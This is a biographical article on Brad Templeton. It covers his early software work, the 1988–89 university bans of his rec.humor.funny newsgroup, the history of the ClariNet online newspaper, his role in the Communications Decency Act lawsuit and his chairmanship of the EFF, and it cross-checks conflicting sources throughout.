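# Brad Templeton: from Usenet and ClariNet to the Electronic Frontier Foundation and self-driving cars

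## Early software, Usenet and the banned joke newsgroup, 1978 to 1989

Brad Templeton (born 1960) is a Canadian software developer who founded the online newspaper ClariNet in 1989. He chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, from 2000 to 2010, and has written about self-driving cars since 2007. He was working on computer networks more than a decade before most people had heard of them, and one of the earliest public disputes over what a network should carry was about something he published. Much of the record comes from Templeton himself, but people on both sides of that dispute also left documents.

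### How Usenet worked

In the late 1970s the main research network in the United States was ARPANET, the government network from which the internet grew. Only organisations doing federally funded research could use it. In 1979 graduate students at Duke University and the University of North Carolina, who had no access, began building their own network, called Usenet, according to American Heritage's *… And Then There Was Usenet* (2026).

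Usenet is a discussion system in which computers copy messages to one another and users read them on a nearby machine. Much of the copying ran over UUCP, a program that let Unix computers exchange files and messages over telephone lines. One computer dialled another and sent it any new messages, which the receiving machine then passed on to other computers it connected to. A Usenet site kept one copy of each message for all its users, whereas an ARPANET mailing list put a separate copy in every subscriber's mailbox. Messages were sorted by topic into newsgroups, such as rec.humor for jokes, and the reading software recorded which messages each user had already seen.

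Anyone could post to an ordinary newsgroup, but in a moderated newsgroup a person approved each message before it went out. No security enforced this in the 1980s. Templeton (2009) explains in *The History of ClariNet.com* that moderation relied on a simple technical and social convention, which people generally respected.

### Personal Software and an account at MIT

Templeton grew up near Toronto and as a teenager wrote programs for the Commodore PET, an early personal computer. He met Peter Jennings, who had written a popular chess program and founded a small software publisher, Personal Software (later VisiCorp), with Dan Fylstra. The company agreed to publish one of Templeton's games and then hired him, by his own account as its first employee. *Brad Templeton's Home Page* lists Time Trek, an early Star Trek-style game for the PET released in 1978, among his products from those years.

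Personal Software's great success was VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston had written in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The company sent Templeton there to help them move it to the PET, the machine he knew best. In 1979, Frankston gave him an ARPANET account at MIT so that they could discuss the work by e-mail. Templeton believes the account changed the direction of his life more than the spreadsheet did.

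Two years later he spent a summer at the company, by then in California, writing most of VisiPlot, a graphing program designed by Mitch Kapor, who later helped found the EFF. VisiPlot was for the IBM PC, which IBM had not yet released, and nobody was allowed to tell Templeton what machine he was programming for. He therefore wrote in C, which is not tied to one type of computer, and used a commercial data network to work on an east coast machine that carried Usenet.

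He wanted the same thing at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, where he was an undergraduate. At first he downloaded discussions and uploaded them to the university's computers by hand. Once back on campus, where he worked part-time for the computer centre, he arranged a regular connection. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker with an interest in the network's growth, paid the international telephone bills. Henry Spencer at the University of Toronto did much the same, dialling in manually until DEC began placing the calls for him too. Templeton dates both efforts to 1981, describes them as independent, and calls them Usenet's first international links.

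Templeton is the only source for that claim, but he made it early and in front of people who could have corrected him. *Net History in Brief* (Templeton, 1989) credited the link to Canada to "Spencer, Templeton". He posted the list to Usenet, where Spencer was an active participant that year, and asked readers to send him additions. Templeton has not claimed to have been ahead of Spencer, and one of the texts he supplies to conference organisers, in *Three and a Half Different Biographies*, makes the more modest claim that he was "one of the first" to set up an international link.

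### Looking Glass Software

From 1983 Templeton ran his own company in Waterloo, Looking Glass Software, whose name played on its first product, ALICE Pascal. ALICE was a syntax-directed editor for Pascal, a common first programming language for students. When a student chose a construct such as a loop, the editor inserted its skeleton, with blanks for the condition and the body. Each blank accepted only what Pascal's grammar permitted there. This prevented errors such as missing semicolons and unclosed blocks, which a beginner using an ordinary text editor would discover only when the compiler rejected the program. The student could still write a program that did the wrong thing. Looking Glass produced versions for the Icon, a computer made for Ontario's schools, and for the IBM PC, Unix and the Atari ST. Templeton later gave ALICE away as freeware.

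The company's other notable product, 3-2-1 Blastoff, was a compiler for Lotus 1-2-3, the dominant spreadsheet of the time. A spreadsheet normally works out what each formula requires every time it recalculates. Blastoff made recalculation faster by translating the formulas once into instructions that the processor could run directly. Intel agreed to bundle Blastoff with its 8087 chip, an add-on that sped up arithmetic, and the payment provided the starting money for ClariNet.

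Templeton is inconsistent about some dates. He has the company running until 1991 in his biographies and until 1996 on his home page, and the two also differ on whether PC World magazine's award to Blastoff came in 1987 or 1988. These discrepancies are minor, but they are a reason to be careful with dates for which he is the only source.

### A newsgroup run like a magazine

Jokes were among the most popular things on Usenet, but the newsgroup for them, rec.humor, was full of comments and complaints about them. In response, Templeton created a moderated newsgroup, rec.humor.funny. The name jokingly implied that it was the funny subset of rec.humor.

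Most moderators of the day removed duplicates and off-topic messages and calmed quarrels, but Templeton selected jokes for quality, as a magazine editor would. He began by picking them from rec.humor, and readers later sent jokes to him directly. He accepted about one in fifty. Usenet's users voted on whether to create new newsgroups, and they had approved his, which gave his authority over it a kind of mandate.

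Templeton accepted offensive jokes but scrambled them with rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. Because the alphabet has twenty-six letters, applying rot13 again restores the text. Anyone could decode the jokes, but nobody would read one by accident, because readers saw a warning and a line of gibberish and had to give a command to unscramble it.

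Sources differ on when the group started. McCarthy (1989) writes in *Censoring rec.humor.funny* that Templeton had run it since 1986. Templeton dates its creation to 7 August 1987, and he also gave the year as 1987 in *Brad Templeton affidavit in CDA lawsuit*, a sworn statement for a later court case. The dates probably differ because Templeton first proposed the group in 1986, as he writes on the Rec.Humor.Funny website.

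Estimates of Rec.Humor.Funny's readership vary with the year and the method. In February 1989 Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist and Usenet pioneer, told the San Jose Mercury News that about 20,000 people read it each day and that it was the most popular of some 500 newsgroups (Philp, 1989, *Computer users worry that Stanford set precedent*). Usenet as a whole then reached about 250,000 users. Later figures are far higher, at about 450,000 on the sales page for the newsgroup's *The Internet Jokebook* and half a million on Templeton's home page.

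Numbers of that size go back to surveys by Brian Reid, a computer scientist at DEC, which Usenet's users called Arbitron after the American radio-ratings firm. Volunteer administrators ran a small program that counted how many people had recently read each newsgroup, using the files in which the reading software kept each user's place. Reid then scaled the sample up to the whole network, so the totals depended on how typical the volunteers' sites were and on a guess at how many users Usenet had. The ranking is more reliable than the totals because it doesn't depend on that guess. Templeton goes further and calls the group the most widely read online publication in the world until Yahoo, but his own timeline records a month, around 1990, in which the newsgroup alt.sex overtook all others.

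### The bans at Waterloo and Stanford

In the autumn of 1988 Templeton sent out a short joke about a Scotsman and a Jew in a restaurant. It relied on the stereotype that both peoples are stingy, and it ended with a punning newspaper headline about the Jewish man's murder. Templeton told McCarthy that he would normally have scrambled such a joke but had forgotten to.

Jonathan Richmond, a graduate student in civil engineering at MIT, objected. Templeton apologised, but Richmond was not satisfied and took his complaint to other newsgroups and then to the Waterloo newspapers, which put it on the front page. In *The first banned blog and blogs for freedom*, Templeton (2005) recalls coverage that linked him with the Nazis and says he decided that silence was the best, if most frustrating, course. A reader who had followed the affair at the time commented under the post that the university had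 kept the story alive because each of its reactions gave the papers something new to print.

The University of Waterloo, through which Templeton distributed the group, cut it off. Accounts of the settlement differ in emphasis. McCarthy wrote in February 1989 that Templeton no longer sent the group out through the university's computer and that the university received only the "G-rated" jokes. According to *A revolting year*, the university's light-hearted official history of 1988, the authorities restored access after "a modest amount of self-censorship was promised". Templeton says only that the bans were reversed over time, without mentioning the concession. Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at Waterloo, pointed out in *Censorship* (1993) that the university's own bookstore was selling collections of jokes from the newsgroup during the ban.

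Stanford's removal of the newsgroup followed a conversation early in December 1988, in which a programmer at the Stanford Data Center mentioned the Canadian controversy to the centre's head, John Sack, without suggesting that he do anything. According to McCarthy, the matter then passed through the computing bureaucracy, the upper administration and the university's lawyers for about a month and a half. No one at Stanford had complained about a joke. On 25 January 1989 officials decided to remove the group, and Sack and Ralph Gorin, the director of Academic Information Resources, purged it from the computers their organisations ran. They put their announcement where the jokes had been, and some readers thought the announcement was a joke. Other Stanford computers, including those of the Computer Science Department, continued to carry the group.

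John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a founder of artificial intelligence, organised the opposition. He circulated a protest statement by e-mail, collected about 120 names, and spoke for twenty minutes with Stanford's president, Donald Kennedy, who had agreed to the removal beforehand. According to McCarthy's notes of the conversation, *Kennedy and rhf* (1989), Kennedy thought the affair minor, was not persuaded, and had handed the question to the Academic Senate, the faculty's governing body.

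The Computer Science faculty adopted the protest unanimously on 21 February. The Senate's steering committee asked the faculty's Committee on Libraries for advice, and on 10 April that committee declared that the university's policy on academic freedom covered computer bulletin boards. The steering committee then asked the vice-president in charge of the computer centres whether he would rather restore the newsgroup or have the full Senate debate it. He restored it, "somewhat grumpily", in McCarthy's words. Kadie (1992) reposted McCarthy's account and the resolutions in *Re: Library's role in campus info. tech.* Templeton's tribute after McCarthy's death, *A John McCarthy story*, gives a simpler version in which the Academic Senate fixes the matter. In McCarthy's account, which is closer to the events, the full Senate never voted.

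### Whether Stanford was right to remove it

Stanford was dealing with a series of racist incidents on campus, and Gorin asked why the university should use computer resources to let an outsider exploit prejudice that it was working to suppress. He also objected that Templeton controlled everything that appeared in the newsgroup, and that comments went to a separate one, rec.humor.d, which someone reading the jokes might never open. In his view, an open forum would have let readers see replies to an offensive joke where it appeared.

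Michael Sperberg-McQueen, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, made a broader case for Stanford's decision on a mailing list for humanities scholars, in Sperberg-McQueen and McCarty's *editing and censoring, cont* (1989). He argued that universities decide every day what to spend money and disk space on, and that declining to support someone's speech is one of those decisions, whereas censorship means trying to shut the speaker out of every venue. In his view, Stanford had not forbidden anyone to read the jokes elsewhere, and it owed its students a place where they did not feel their worth "constantly under attack".

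McCarthy accepted that Stanford had the legal right to do as it pleased, but argued that newsgroups were the magazines of a future universal library, so a university should add or remove them by the same criteria as books. Libraries turn books down because they cost money and take up shelf space. A newsgroup cost next to nothing to keep, and removing this one had taken several hours of programmers' time. That left disapproval of the content as the reason, and a university library does not withdraw books on that ground. Nor does a library require each book to contain its own rebuttal, which answers much of Gorin's point about moderation.

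Stanford's selective ban also weakened its case. The university left rec.humor alone, although the jokes there were just as offensive, and it carried newsgroups on illegal drugs and sexual techniques that Gorin told the Mercury News he did not know about.

The library comparison is imperfect because librarians select for quality as well as cost, while the newsgroups arrived in bulk without anyone selecting them. Prabhakar Ragde, a Waterloo computer scientist writing about a later ban on sexual newsgroups, asked whether a university library with ten times the space and budget would subscribe to the National Enquirer. Ragde (1994), in *Newsgroups*, also rejected the advice that people who take offence should simply not read. He argued that laws on hate literature exist to prevent a climate in which some people cannot take part fully, and a rot13 warning does not prevent that. McCarthy had the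 stronger argument about Stanford's actual decision, which officials made in private, without a complaint, and applied to one newsgroup out of 500. But he did not show that a university could never draw up a fair policy for choosing among newsgroups.

Some critics have since argued that the episode shaped Silicon Valley's attitude to hate speech. McCarthy did intend his principle to apply beyond the university. He compared newsgroups with printed books in the fifteenth century and thought it a bad idea to begin the history of electronic communication with censorship. But the dispute was about a university's duties to its own members, so its connection to the rules of commercial platforms founded a decade or more later is tenuous.

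The bans publicized the newsgroup, and Templeton credits them with making it the most widely read on Usenet. It was already popular, so the size of the effect is unknown, but Spafford's ranking dates from the month after Stanford removed the group.

### "The world's longest running blog"

Templeton's biographies describe rec.humor.funny as the world's longest-running blog, although the word "weblog" dates only from 1997. On the Rec.Humor.Funny website, he defines a blog as a series of new items on the web with a coherent and personal editorial voice, a definition he cheerfully admits is convenient. He counts Usenet newsgroups as part of the web because Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, included them in it.

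Even on these terms it was not the first. Templeton says the first was mod.ber, a moderated newsgroup in which Brian Redman and some friends pointed readers to interesting discussions around the network. He dates it to late 1983 in one place and 1984 in others. Mod.ber lasted only a few months (Templeton, 2007, *Happy 20th Birthday, rec.humor.funny*), so it was not the longest-running.

RISKS Digest is a more serious rival. Peter Neumann has edited it since 1985, and it covers the dangers of computer systems. Telecom Digest, a mailing list on telephony, goes back to 1981. When a commenter raised both in 2005, Templeton replied that they were moderated discussions whose editors did not reject relevant messages for not being good enough, while he had rejected 98 per cent of what he saw. The distinction is real, but he conceded that it was subtle and that Neumann might have done some editing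 for quality. If RISKS counts as a blog, it predates Templeton's newsgroup by two years.

The claim is also true only if the newsgroup is still running. Templeton edited it until 1992, Maddi Hausmann until 1995, and Jim Griffith until the late 2010s. Templeton now maintains it and describes it on his home page as "in disrepair".

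## The ClariNet online newspaper, 1989 to 1998

By the late 1980s Templeton was spending so much time on Usenet, much of it on rec.humor.funny, that he decided he had to give it up or make a living from it. His idea of selling news grew out of the popularity of the syndicated humour columnist Dave Barry. Fans were typing Barry's weekly newspaper column into their computers and sharing it without permission, and one underground mailing list had at least 2,000 readers. Templeton asked the syndicate, Tribune Media Services, whether he could publish the column legally. He wrote in *Business on the Internet?*, an essay from about 1993, that the reaction was "You're who? You want to do what?" He then turned to a larger project, an entire newspaper assembled from the newswires that already supplied dial-up services such as CompuServe.

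### The NSFNET rule

Long-distance internet traffic in the United States ran over NSFNET, a backbone that linked the regional networks. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for part of it and restricted its use. Under the draft policy in force from 1988 to mid-1990, traffic had to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities" (Kahin, 1990, *Commercialization of the Internet*).

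Most people understood this as a ban on business. Templeton argued that the rule concerned the purpose of the traffic, not whether anyone had paid for it. If a university bought a newspaper for research and education, it could ask for delivery over the backbone, which it was entitled to use. He says he persuaded Stephen Wolff, the director of NSFNET, fairly easily.

Templeton is the only source for that conversation, but the Harvard report makes it believable. Wolff spoke at the workshop in March 1990. Kahin lists ClariNet among the fee-based services then on the internet and calls the marketing of commercial services to universities "permissible", although the guidelines asked the NSF to review each case. Officials also made exceptions for others. Cerf (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls getting permission in 1988 to connect MCI Mail, a commercial e-mail service,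 and connecting it the following summer. In the same discussion, John Curran, who connected customers through the regional networks, remembers having to ask even commercial firms for their research or educational purpose until the policy changed in 1991. NSFNET's policy of June 1992 still limited the backbone to research and education.

Businesses needed another route, and some had telephone links to UUNET, a company that distributed Usenet and received no government money. Others could get the news from a neighbour that had received it over the backbone. Stanford, for example, could pass its copy to a firm in Silicon Valley over a local line, and ClariNet gave a discount to customers who did this. ClariNet sent its bills by older channels until the restrictions began to disappear.

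The argument fit the local relays less well than the sale to Stanford, because ClariNet was rewarding universities for supplying businesses that could not have used the backbone themselves. Templeton answered that the news had crossed the backbone for an approved purpose, and that the people who made the rules had no interest in where it went afterwards.

### Announcement and first customer

Templeton announced ClariNet on Usenet on 8 June 1989. Some of the replies were very hostile, and he later wrote that opponents of commerce on the "information highway" seemed to think it should be illegal to drive trucks on it. Some of the hostility may have come from confusion with In Moderation Network, a service that Geoff Goodfellow, another longtime user, proposed at about the same time. It would have charged for moderated versions of existing Usenet discussions. In December 1993 Templeton was still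 explaining on a mailing list that ClariNet had never planned to do this, and that it paid for everything it published and took none of it from the network.

He had announced too soon, because Comtex, the Virginia company that was going to supply the news, then changed its terms to ones he could not afford. Most of Comtex's material came from United Press International (UPI), a once-great newswire in decline, so he directly approached UPI's Toronto office, which agreed to a minimum royalty that started very low and rose to only $2,000 a month. He added Newsbytes, a small newswire about computers, and tried Tribune again.

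This time the receptionist offered to connect him to the vice-president for online sales. Since then, Prodigy, an online service backed by IBM and Sears, had asked for a column by the sportscaster Howard Cosell. Tribune's staff had laughed and named a price of $10,000, and Prodigy had accepted at once. The syndicate now had a division for online customers. It let Templeton pay what a newspaper of ClariNet's circulation would pay, and ClariNet began carrying Dave Barry's column.

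The first customer was Stanford, which had removed rec.humor.funny from its computers that January. ClariNet delivered its first news there in September 1989.

### From the newswire to the reader

UPI stories reached ClariNet by satellite. Reporters labelled each one with a five-letter code, three letters for the subject and two for the location. Many typed "xx" to mean "unknown", although UPI's code book assigned it to sex. Many unrelated stories therefore appeared in ClariNet's sex newsgroup, one of its most popular, until Templeton wrote rules for guessing what the reporter had meant. The text of the stories followed no fixed format, and the software needed changing whenever a bureau hired someone with different habits.

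The software then turned the story into a Usenet message and placed it in one or more newsgroups whose names began with "clari". A story about a computer company's lawsuit, for example, could go under both technology and law, and the reading software would show it to each person only once. ClariNet then sent the message to the customer's computer. The "clari" newsgroups used Usenet's software but were separate from the public ones. ClariNet warned customers in its setup instructions that a common news program passed everything on by default, so they had to exclude the "clari" groups.

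Storing the news locally made it practical to read every day. Existing online services charged by the hour to search a distant database through a slow modem, whereas ClariNet's readers could skim headlines instantly without hourly charges. The service had about 200 categories by 1993. By 1997 it had over 500 and carried more than 2,000 stories and photographs a day.

Advertising on Usenet annoyed people, so ClariNet promoted itself by giving news away. Its free newsgroup, biz.clarinet.sample, carried real stories on a topic that changed every week or so. When an administrator asked about the charge, Templeton (1990) replied in *how to get biz.clarinet ?* that sites could distribute the group freely within Usenet. Sites could also try the full service free. Templeton expected readers to get used to it and then resist anyone who tried to cancel it.

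### The UPI cut-off and "M5 reliability"

Canadian internet connections were slow and expensive, and in November 1991 Templeton moved the company to Sunnyvale, California. He left the original equipment running in Waterloo and installed a duplicate set in Sunnyvale, which received UPI's news from a different satellite. Each office sent every story to every customer. Usenet computers reject messages they already have, so customers kept only the copy that arrived first. If one office failed, the news would still arrive from the other.

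Templeton had also written an alarm that tracked the usual gap between stories on each wire and went off when a gap grew too long. It went off one morning in the autumn of 1993 because California had received nothing from UPI for several hours. UPI's support desk eventually found that UPI had disabled his account. Templeton believes UPI wanted to force him to pay much more. But UPI's Canadian office had not cut him off, so its news still reached Waterloo and went out to customers.

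He calls this "M5 reliability", after a computer in *Star Trek* that takes control of the ship and kills a crewman sent to switch it off. An M5 system keeps running even when people with the authority to stop it try to. But Templeton had designed the duplicate feeds to survive broken equipment. They survived UPI's decision only because UPI had two offices and one of them didn't act.

The feeds also kept delivering news that ClariNet might no longer have the right to sell. To protect himself, Templeton bought UPI's news through Comtex, which held a long-term licence to it, and asked Comtex to backdate the contract to the day his UPI contract had ended. UPI pressured Comtex, which backed out. Templeton then had to accept UPI's terms, a month-to-month contract at several times his old rate.

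He was already negotiating with the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters, and he now hurried to replace UPI with them. Both had stronger reputations, but Reuters did not sort stories by topic at the service level ClariNet was buying, and AP did little sorting. Templeton had begun writing software to classify stories automatically, using the many stories UPI's reporters had already coded as examples. The software showed promise, but he had only two months, so he quickly built a system for people to review and classify the stories, and hired journalism graduates, who were cheap, to do the work.

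Two months later, ClariNet dropped UPI but kept the human editors. In the press release announcing its purchase of ClariNet, Individual, Inc. (1997) praised the company's use of editors along with a "fuzzy logic" system that helped them group and cross-reference stories. The release also lists UPI among ClariNet's major sources, although Templeton says he had sworn never to do business with UPI again. He does not say whether ClariNet later went back to it.

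### Selling to whole sites

ClariNet charged each customer according to the number of people on its network, which the customer usually knew. The price per person was very low because only some of those people would read the news. Some customers wanted to pay only for actual readers and pass the charge on to them, but Templeton refused. He compared his pricing to a cable television package, which makes more money than selling channels individually even though most people watch only a few. A flat fee encouraged more people to read, which made the subscription harder to cancel.

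At its peak, ClariNet claimed about 1.7 million paid subscribers, more than the daily circulation of any American newspaper except the Wall Street Journal and USA Today. It counted as a subscriber anyone with access for whom it received a fee, and many of these people never opened the newspaper. Templeton puts the real readership at about a sixth of the total, or some 280,000 people. ClariNet estimated this by counting readers in the server logs of some sites and applying the results to the rest.

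Earlier documents show the total rising. *ClariNet Affidavit in ACLU, et al v. Reno*, Templeton's statement for a 1996 lawsuit in which ClariNet was a plaintiff, gives about 1.2 million "paying subscribers". Individual, Inc. counted 1.5 million "licensed readers" in early 1997, which is the more accurate term. ClariNet's annual revenue was then about $3.9 million, or roughly 22 cents a month for each licensed reader. It received only about ten cents a month for each customer of Netcom, a large internet provider. Netcom supplied almost 20 per cent of ClariNet's business, so at that price it may have accounted for around 650,000 subscribers, about two-fifths of the circulation.

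### Electronic books

Templeton wanted to sell books in the same way. In 1992 and 1993 he worked on the "Library of Tomorrow", a plan to let readers take as many books as they wanted for a flat price. The main result was an electronic anthology of all the 1993 nominees for the Hugo award for science fiction and the short fiction nominated for the Nebula award. ClariNet released it before Hugo voting closed on 31 July so that voters could read every nominee.

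Readers could download the anthology or buy it on CD-ROM. Templeton noted in the announcement, *Available via FTP, online or on CD-ROM*, that publishing rights restricted two of the novellas to the United States. He preferred the online edition because he could correct a mistake for the next buyer, but the disc sold considerably better. He later called the anthology the world's first major e-book project using current fiction, according to *Hugo - Nebula Anthology 1993*, a web page about the disc.

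### Growth, venture capital and the sale

ClariNet took in about $100,000 in its first year and made a small loss. Templeton says it was profitable from the second year and doubled its sales every year until he sold it. In 1997 the trade publication Tech Monitor also reported that sales had doubled every year, but the sales figures imply slower growth. If 1990 was the first full year, sales grew by an average of about 84 per cent a year to reach $3.9 million by 1996, while doubling every year would have brought them to $6.4 million.

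When venture capitalists approached him, Templeton saw no need for their money. ClariNet was profitable and growing quickly, and he knew the internet well enough to see that much of the hype about it was unfounded. He now regards seeing no need for investment as his main misjudgement, because he underestimated the part of the hype that was true. New competitors had enough money to give news away and see what happened, and he thinks ClariNet could have kept up only with outside investment.

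He had reached a similar view before the sale. In 1997 he told Tech Monitor that ClariNet was too small for the next stage and that he had considered both venture capital and a public offering. But investment might not have given the company a lasting business. Templeton says that many well-funded rivals wasted their money, and that advertising did not reliably support free content until Google and Overture developed search advertising.

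By then the managers also disagreed about what to do next. Templeton wanted to extend flat pricing to a network of websites, which would divide one monthly fee according to their popularity. Roy Folk, who had joined as president in 1994, wanted to build NaviLinks, a tool for adding useful links to web pages. Templeton approved NaviLinks without much enthusiasm, and the company began to make small losses because of the spending.

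The bankers he hired talked of a price of $75 million, but ClariNet's profits made a high price harder to justify. They gave buyers a realistic idea of what the business could earn, whereas a company that had never made money could promise far more. Individual, a personalised news service in Massachusetts almost ten times larger, eventually bought ClariNet. Individual, Inc.'s *Form 8-K* (1997) records that the sale closed on 18 June 1997 for about 1,475,000 shares, including those set aside for employees' stock options.

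Templeton values Individual Inc.'s purchase of ClariNet at about $8.5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Individual Inc. Will Buy ClariNet* reported $7.7 million, which matches the share price on the last trading day before the announcement. Individual also took on the $500,000 that ClariNet owed its bankers, which would explain part of the difference if Templeton included it. Templeton says ClariNet had about 45 employees at the sale, while the buyer put the number at 40.

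Templeton had accepted stock because he expected Individual's depressed share price to recover. But on 2 November 1997, less than five months after the sale, Individual agreed to merge into a competitor, Desktop Data, according to Desktop Data's *Prospectus/Joint Proxy Statement*. Desktop Data's chief executive had already turned down a chance to buy ClariNet and had no plans for it. The merged company, NewsEdge, laid off staff and eventually spun ClariNet out to Folk and other managers. ClariNet became profitable again with fewer people but won few new customers, and a competitor, Yellowbrix, later bought it. Stanford was still subscribing in 2005, when its readers defeated an attempt to cancel the subscription.

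### Whether ClariNet was the first dot-com

Templeton defines a dot-com as a company created to use the internet as its platform for business, either to sell or to deliver over it. This excludes older firms that merely went online. Symbolics registered the first .com domain, but that did not make it an internet business. Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), which registered the second, built the first ARPANET routers, but it too existed before the network did.

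UUNET is harder to exclude. It began in 1987, two years before ClariNet, and its founder created it to connect computers to Usenet and the internet. Templeton puts it in a separate category, the "dot-net", for companies that sell the connection. When he announced the anniversary on the technology site Slashdot, readers challenged him on this, and he replied that there had to be dot-nets before there could be dot-coms (btempleton, 2009, *20th Anniversary of the Dawn of Dot-Com*). His distinction matches how most people use "dot-com", which usually suggests an online shop or publisher, but if selling access counts, UUNET came first.

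Another critic on Slashdot thought it absurd to speak of a dot-com four years before Mosaic, the browser that popularised the web. If a dot-com has to be on the web, the best candidate for the first is Global Network Navigator (GNN), which the publisher O'Reilly launched as the web was emerging and planned to support with advertising. Templeton calls it the first serious commercial website and agrees that it may be the first dot-com under that definition.

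Even under Templeton's own definition, nobody has shown that ClariNet had no predecessor. Kahin's 1990 report also mentions FAST, a nonprofit that brokered parts over the internet, but doesn't say when it started. David Coursey supported the claim in an anniversary column, *20 years ago today* (Coursey 2009), but he was a friend of Templeton's and a former ClariNet user, and he relied on Templeton's account. Templeton told his Slashdot critics it was "entirely possible" that someone had done it earlier and kept quiet. In his history of the company, he admits that "there is a tendency to write definitions that support the case".

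Templeton had made a narrower claim in 1993, before the dot-com boom. In the message that distinguished ClariNet from In Moderation Network, he called them the first two information businesses proposed for Usenet, and added that carriers such as UUNET were older. Goodfellow announced his plan shortly after Templeton and never fully got it going, so ClariNet was the first of the two to deliver anything to a paying customer.

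## Free speech law and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1996 to the 2010s

On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act (CDA), which made it a crime to put "indecent" material online where minors could reach it. The law could have sent Templeton to prison for some of the jokes on rec.humor.funny, which two universities had banned in 1988 and 1989. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the day Clinton signed it, and ClariNet and the EFF were among the twenty plaintiffs.

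### The suit against the Communications Decency Act

In its complaint, the ACLU challenged two provisions. One banned knowingly sending an "indecent" message to anyone under 18. The other banned displaying sexual or excretory material where someone under 18 could see it, if the material was "patently offensive" by community standards. Each offence carried up to two years in prison. Publishers had a defence if they checked readers' ages, for example by requiring a credit card, or took other effective steps in good faith to keep minors out.

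Templeton said in his affidavit that he had "no idea" what "indecent" or "patently offensive" meant. ClariNet did not censor its newswire stories, so a few contained four-letter words or explicit accounts of rape. ClariNet might face prosecution for stories that a print newspaper could run without risk, and for jokes that had already appeared in books.

Templeton also could not find out which readers were minors, because ClariNet sold to whole sites and had no direct contact with most of the people who read its newspaper. The jokes went to tens of thousands of sites that ClariNet did not control. He intended to keep publishing the news as before but was unsure about the jokes. He also expected ClariNet to lose customers as nervous providers dropped anything that might be indecent.

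ClariNet (1997) argued on its website that the government could regulate radio and television because the airwaves were scarce and broadcasters needed licences, but that nothing comparable limited the number of online publishers. It said newspapers that moved online under the Communications Decency Act would become a "second class press" with less protection than they had on paper. ClariNet thought parents should decide what their children read.

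The government argued mainly that children needed protection from sexual material, and it relied on earlier rulings that had allowed limits on selling such material to minors and on broadcasting it. It also argued that the law left adults other ways to communicate and applied only to people who knew they were reaching a minor. It added that publishers could protect themselves by tagging indecent messages so that software could block them.

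A panel of three federal judges stopped enforcement of the Communications Decency Act's indecency provisions in June 1996. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld their decision in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* on 26 June 1997, eight days after Templeton's sale of ClariNet closed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven of the nine justices, and the other two agreed in part.

The Court accepted that protecting children was a legitimate and important goal. But the law suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive, and the government had not shown that milder measures, such as filtering software for parents, would be less effective. Because Congress had not defined "indecent", people would avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Requiring that the sender know a minor would receive the message gave speakers little protection, since most online forums were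 open to everyone and an opponent could silence a discussion by announcing that a child was present. The Court also agreed that the scarcity argument for regulating broadcasters did not apply online.

The Court also rejected the argument that tagging made the law constitutional, because a publisher could not know whether the recipient's software would block a tagged message. Templeton's rot13 warnings had the same weakness, since any teenager could unscramble the joke. The Court struck down the ban on "patently offensive" displays and removed "indecent" from the other provision, but left the ban on obscene material in force.

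ClariNet announced that the Court had ruled "in favor of ClariNet", which was accurate but overstated the company's role. The ACLU had led and funded the case, and the American Library Association had led a second group of plaintiffs. Templeton contributed evidence of how the law would affect one working publisher.

### Chairing the EFF

Templeton had been close to the EFF since its founding in 1990, and he joined its board in the late 1990s. The board elected him chairman in early 2000, after a turbulent period that had left the organization with only a handful of staff. He held the post until 2010.

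A nonprofit's board sets general policy, oversees finances and appoints the executive director, who manages the staff. The chairman leads the board but does not run the organisation or argue its cases. In *Announcement by Brad Templeton*, his statement on stepping down, Templeton called the EFF's board a "board of equals" and his own management style "very laissez-faire". He thought one of the best things the board had done was to bring back Shari Steele, a former legal director, as executive director. The board also recruited Cindy Cohn, who had fought export controls on encryption, as legal director. During the decade the budget and staff more than tripled, and by 2010 the EFF employed about 30 people.

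Those employees and outside lawyers fought the cases the EFF became known for. In *MGM v. Grokster*, they defended StreamCast against entertainment companies. StreamCast's software let people exchange files directly. A 1984 ruling on the Betamax video recorder had protected the makers of technology with substantial lawful uses. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against StreamCast but left the Betamax rule in place. Templeton admitted the loss, but thought the decision was narrow enough to show other developers how to avoid liability.

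Later that year the EFF sued Sony BMG over copy-protection software on more than 24 million music CDs, and Templeton counted the result among the EFF's victories. In 2006 the EFF filed *Hepting v. AT&T*, accusing the telephone company of giving the National Security Agency access to its customers' communications. Congress then granted the phone companies retroactive immunity, which Templeton took as a sign that the EFF had "hit a nerve". The purpose of the suit was to have the court examine the surveillance, and the immunity prevented that.

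He stayed on the board after 2010. The EFF now lists him as Chairman Emeritus, after two decades as a director, and says he works on the civil rights implications of new technologies.

*Brad Templeton Biography*, a profile that the Usenet provider NewsDemon published while he was still EFF chairman, also lists him on the boards of BitTorrent, Inc. and the Foresight Institute, then called the Foresight Nanotech Institute. BitTorrent developed file-sharing software in which people downloading a large file also send pieces of it to one another, so no single server has to supply everyone. His seat there overlapped with the EFF's work, because the EFF's technologists were exposing cable companies that interfered with file-sharing. The Foresight Institute promoted molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of materials and machines atom by atom, and monitored its risks.

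### Copyright and parody

*10 Big Myths about copyright explained*, which Templeton wrote in 1994, corrected beliefs that were then common on Usenet. Many people thought they could copy anything that lacked a copyright notice, but American law had protected almost all new original work without one since April 1989. Giving copies away was still an infringement, although it could reduce the damages. Posting a message to Usenet did not place it in the public domain, even if it implied permission for Usenet's automatic copying. Templeton acknowledged that his work as a publisher biased him on copyright.

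Templeton told people who defended copying as free advertising that the owner should decide whether to accept the advertising, and gave an example from ClariNet. Someone had forwarded Dave Barry's column to a mailing list without asking, and the newspaper chain that employed Barry withdrew the column from the net, including from paying readers.

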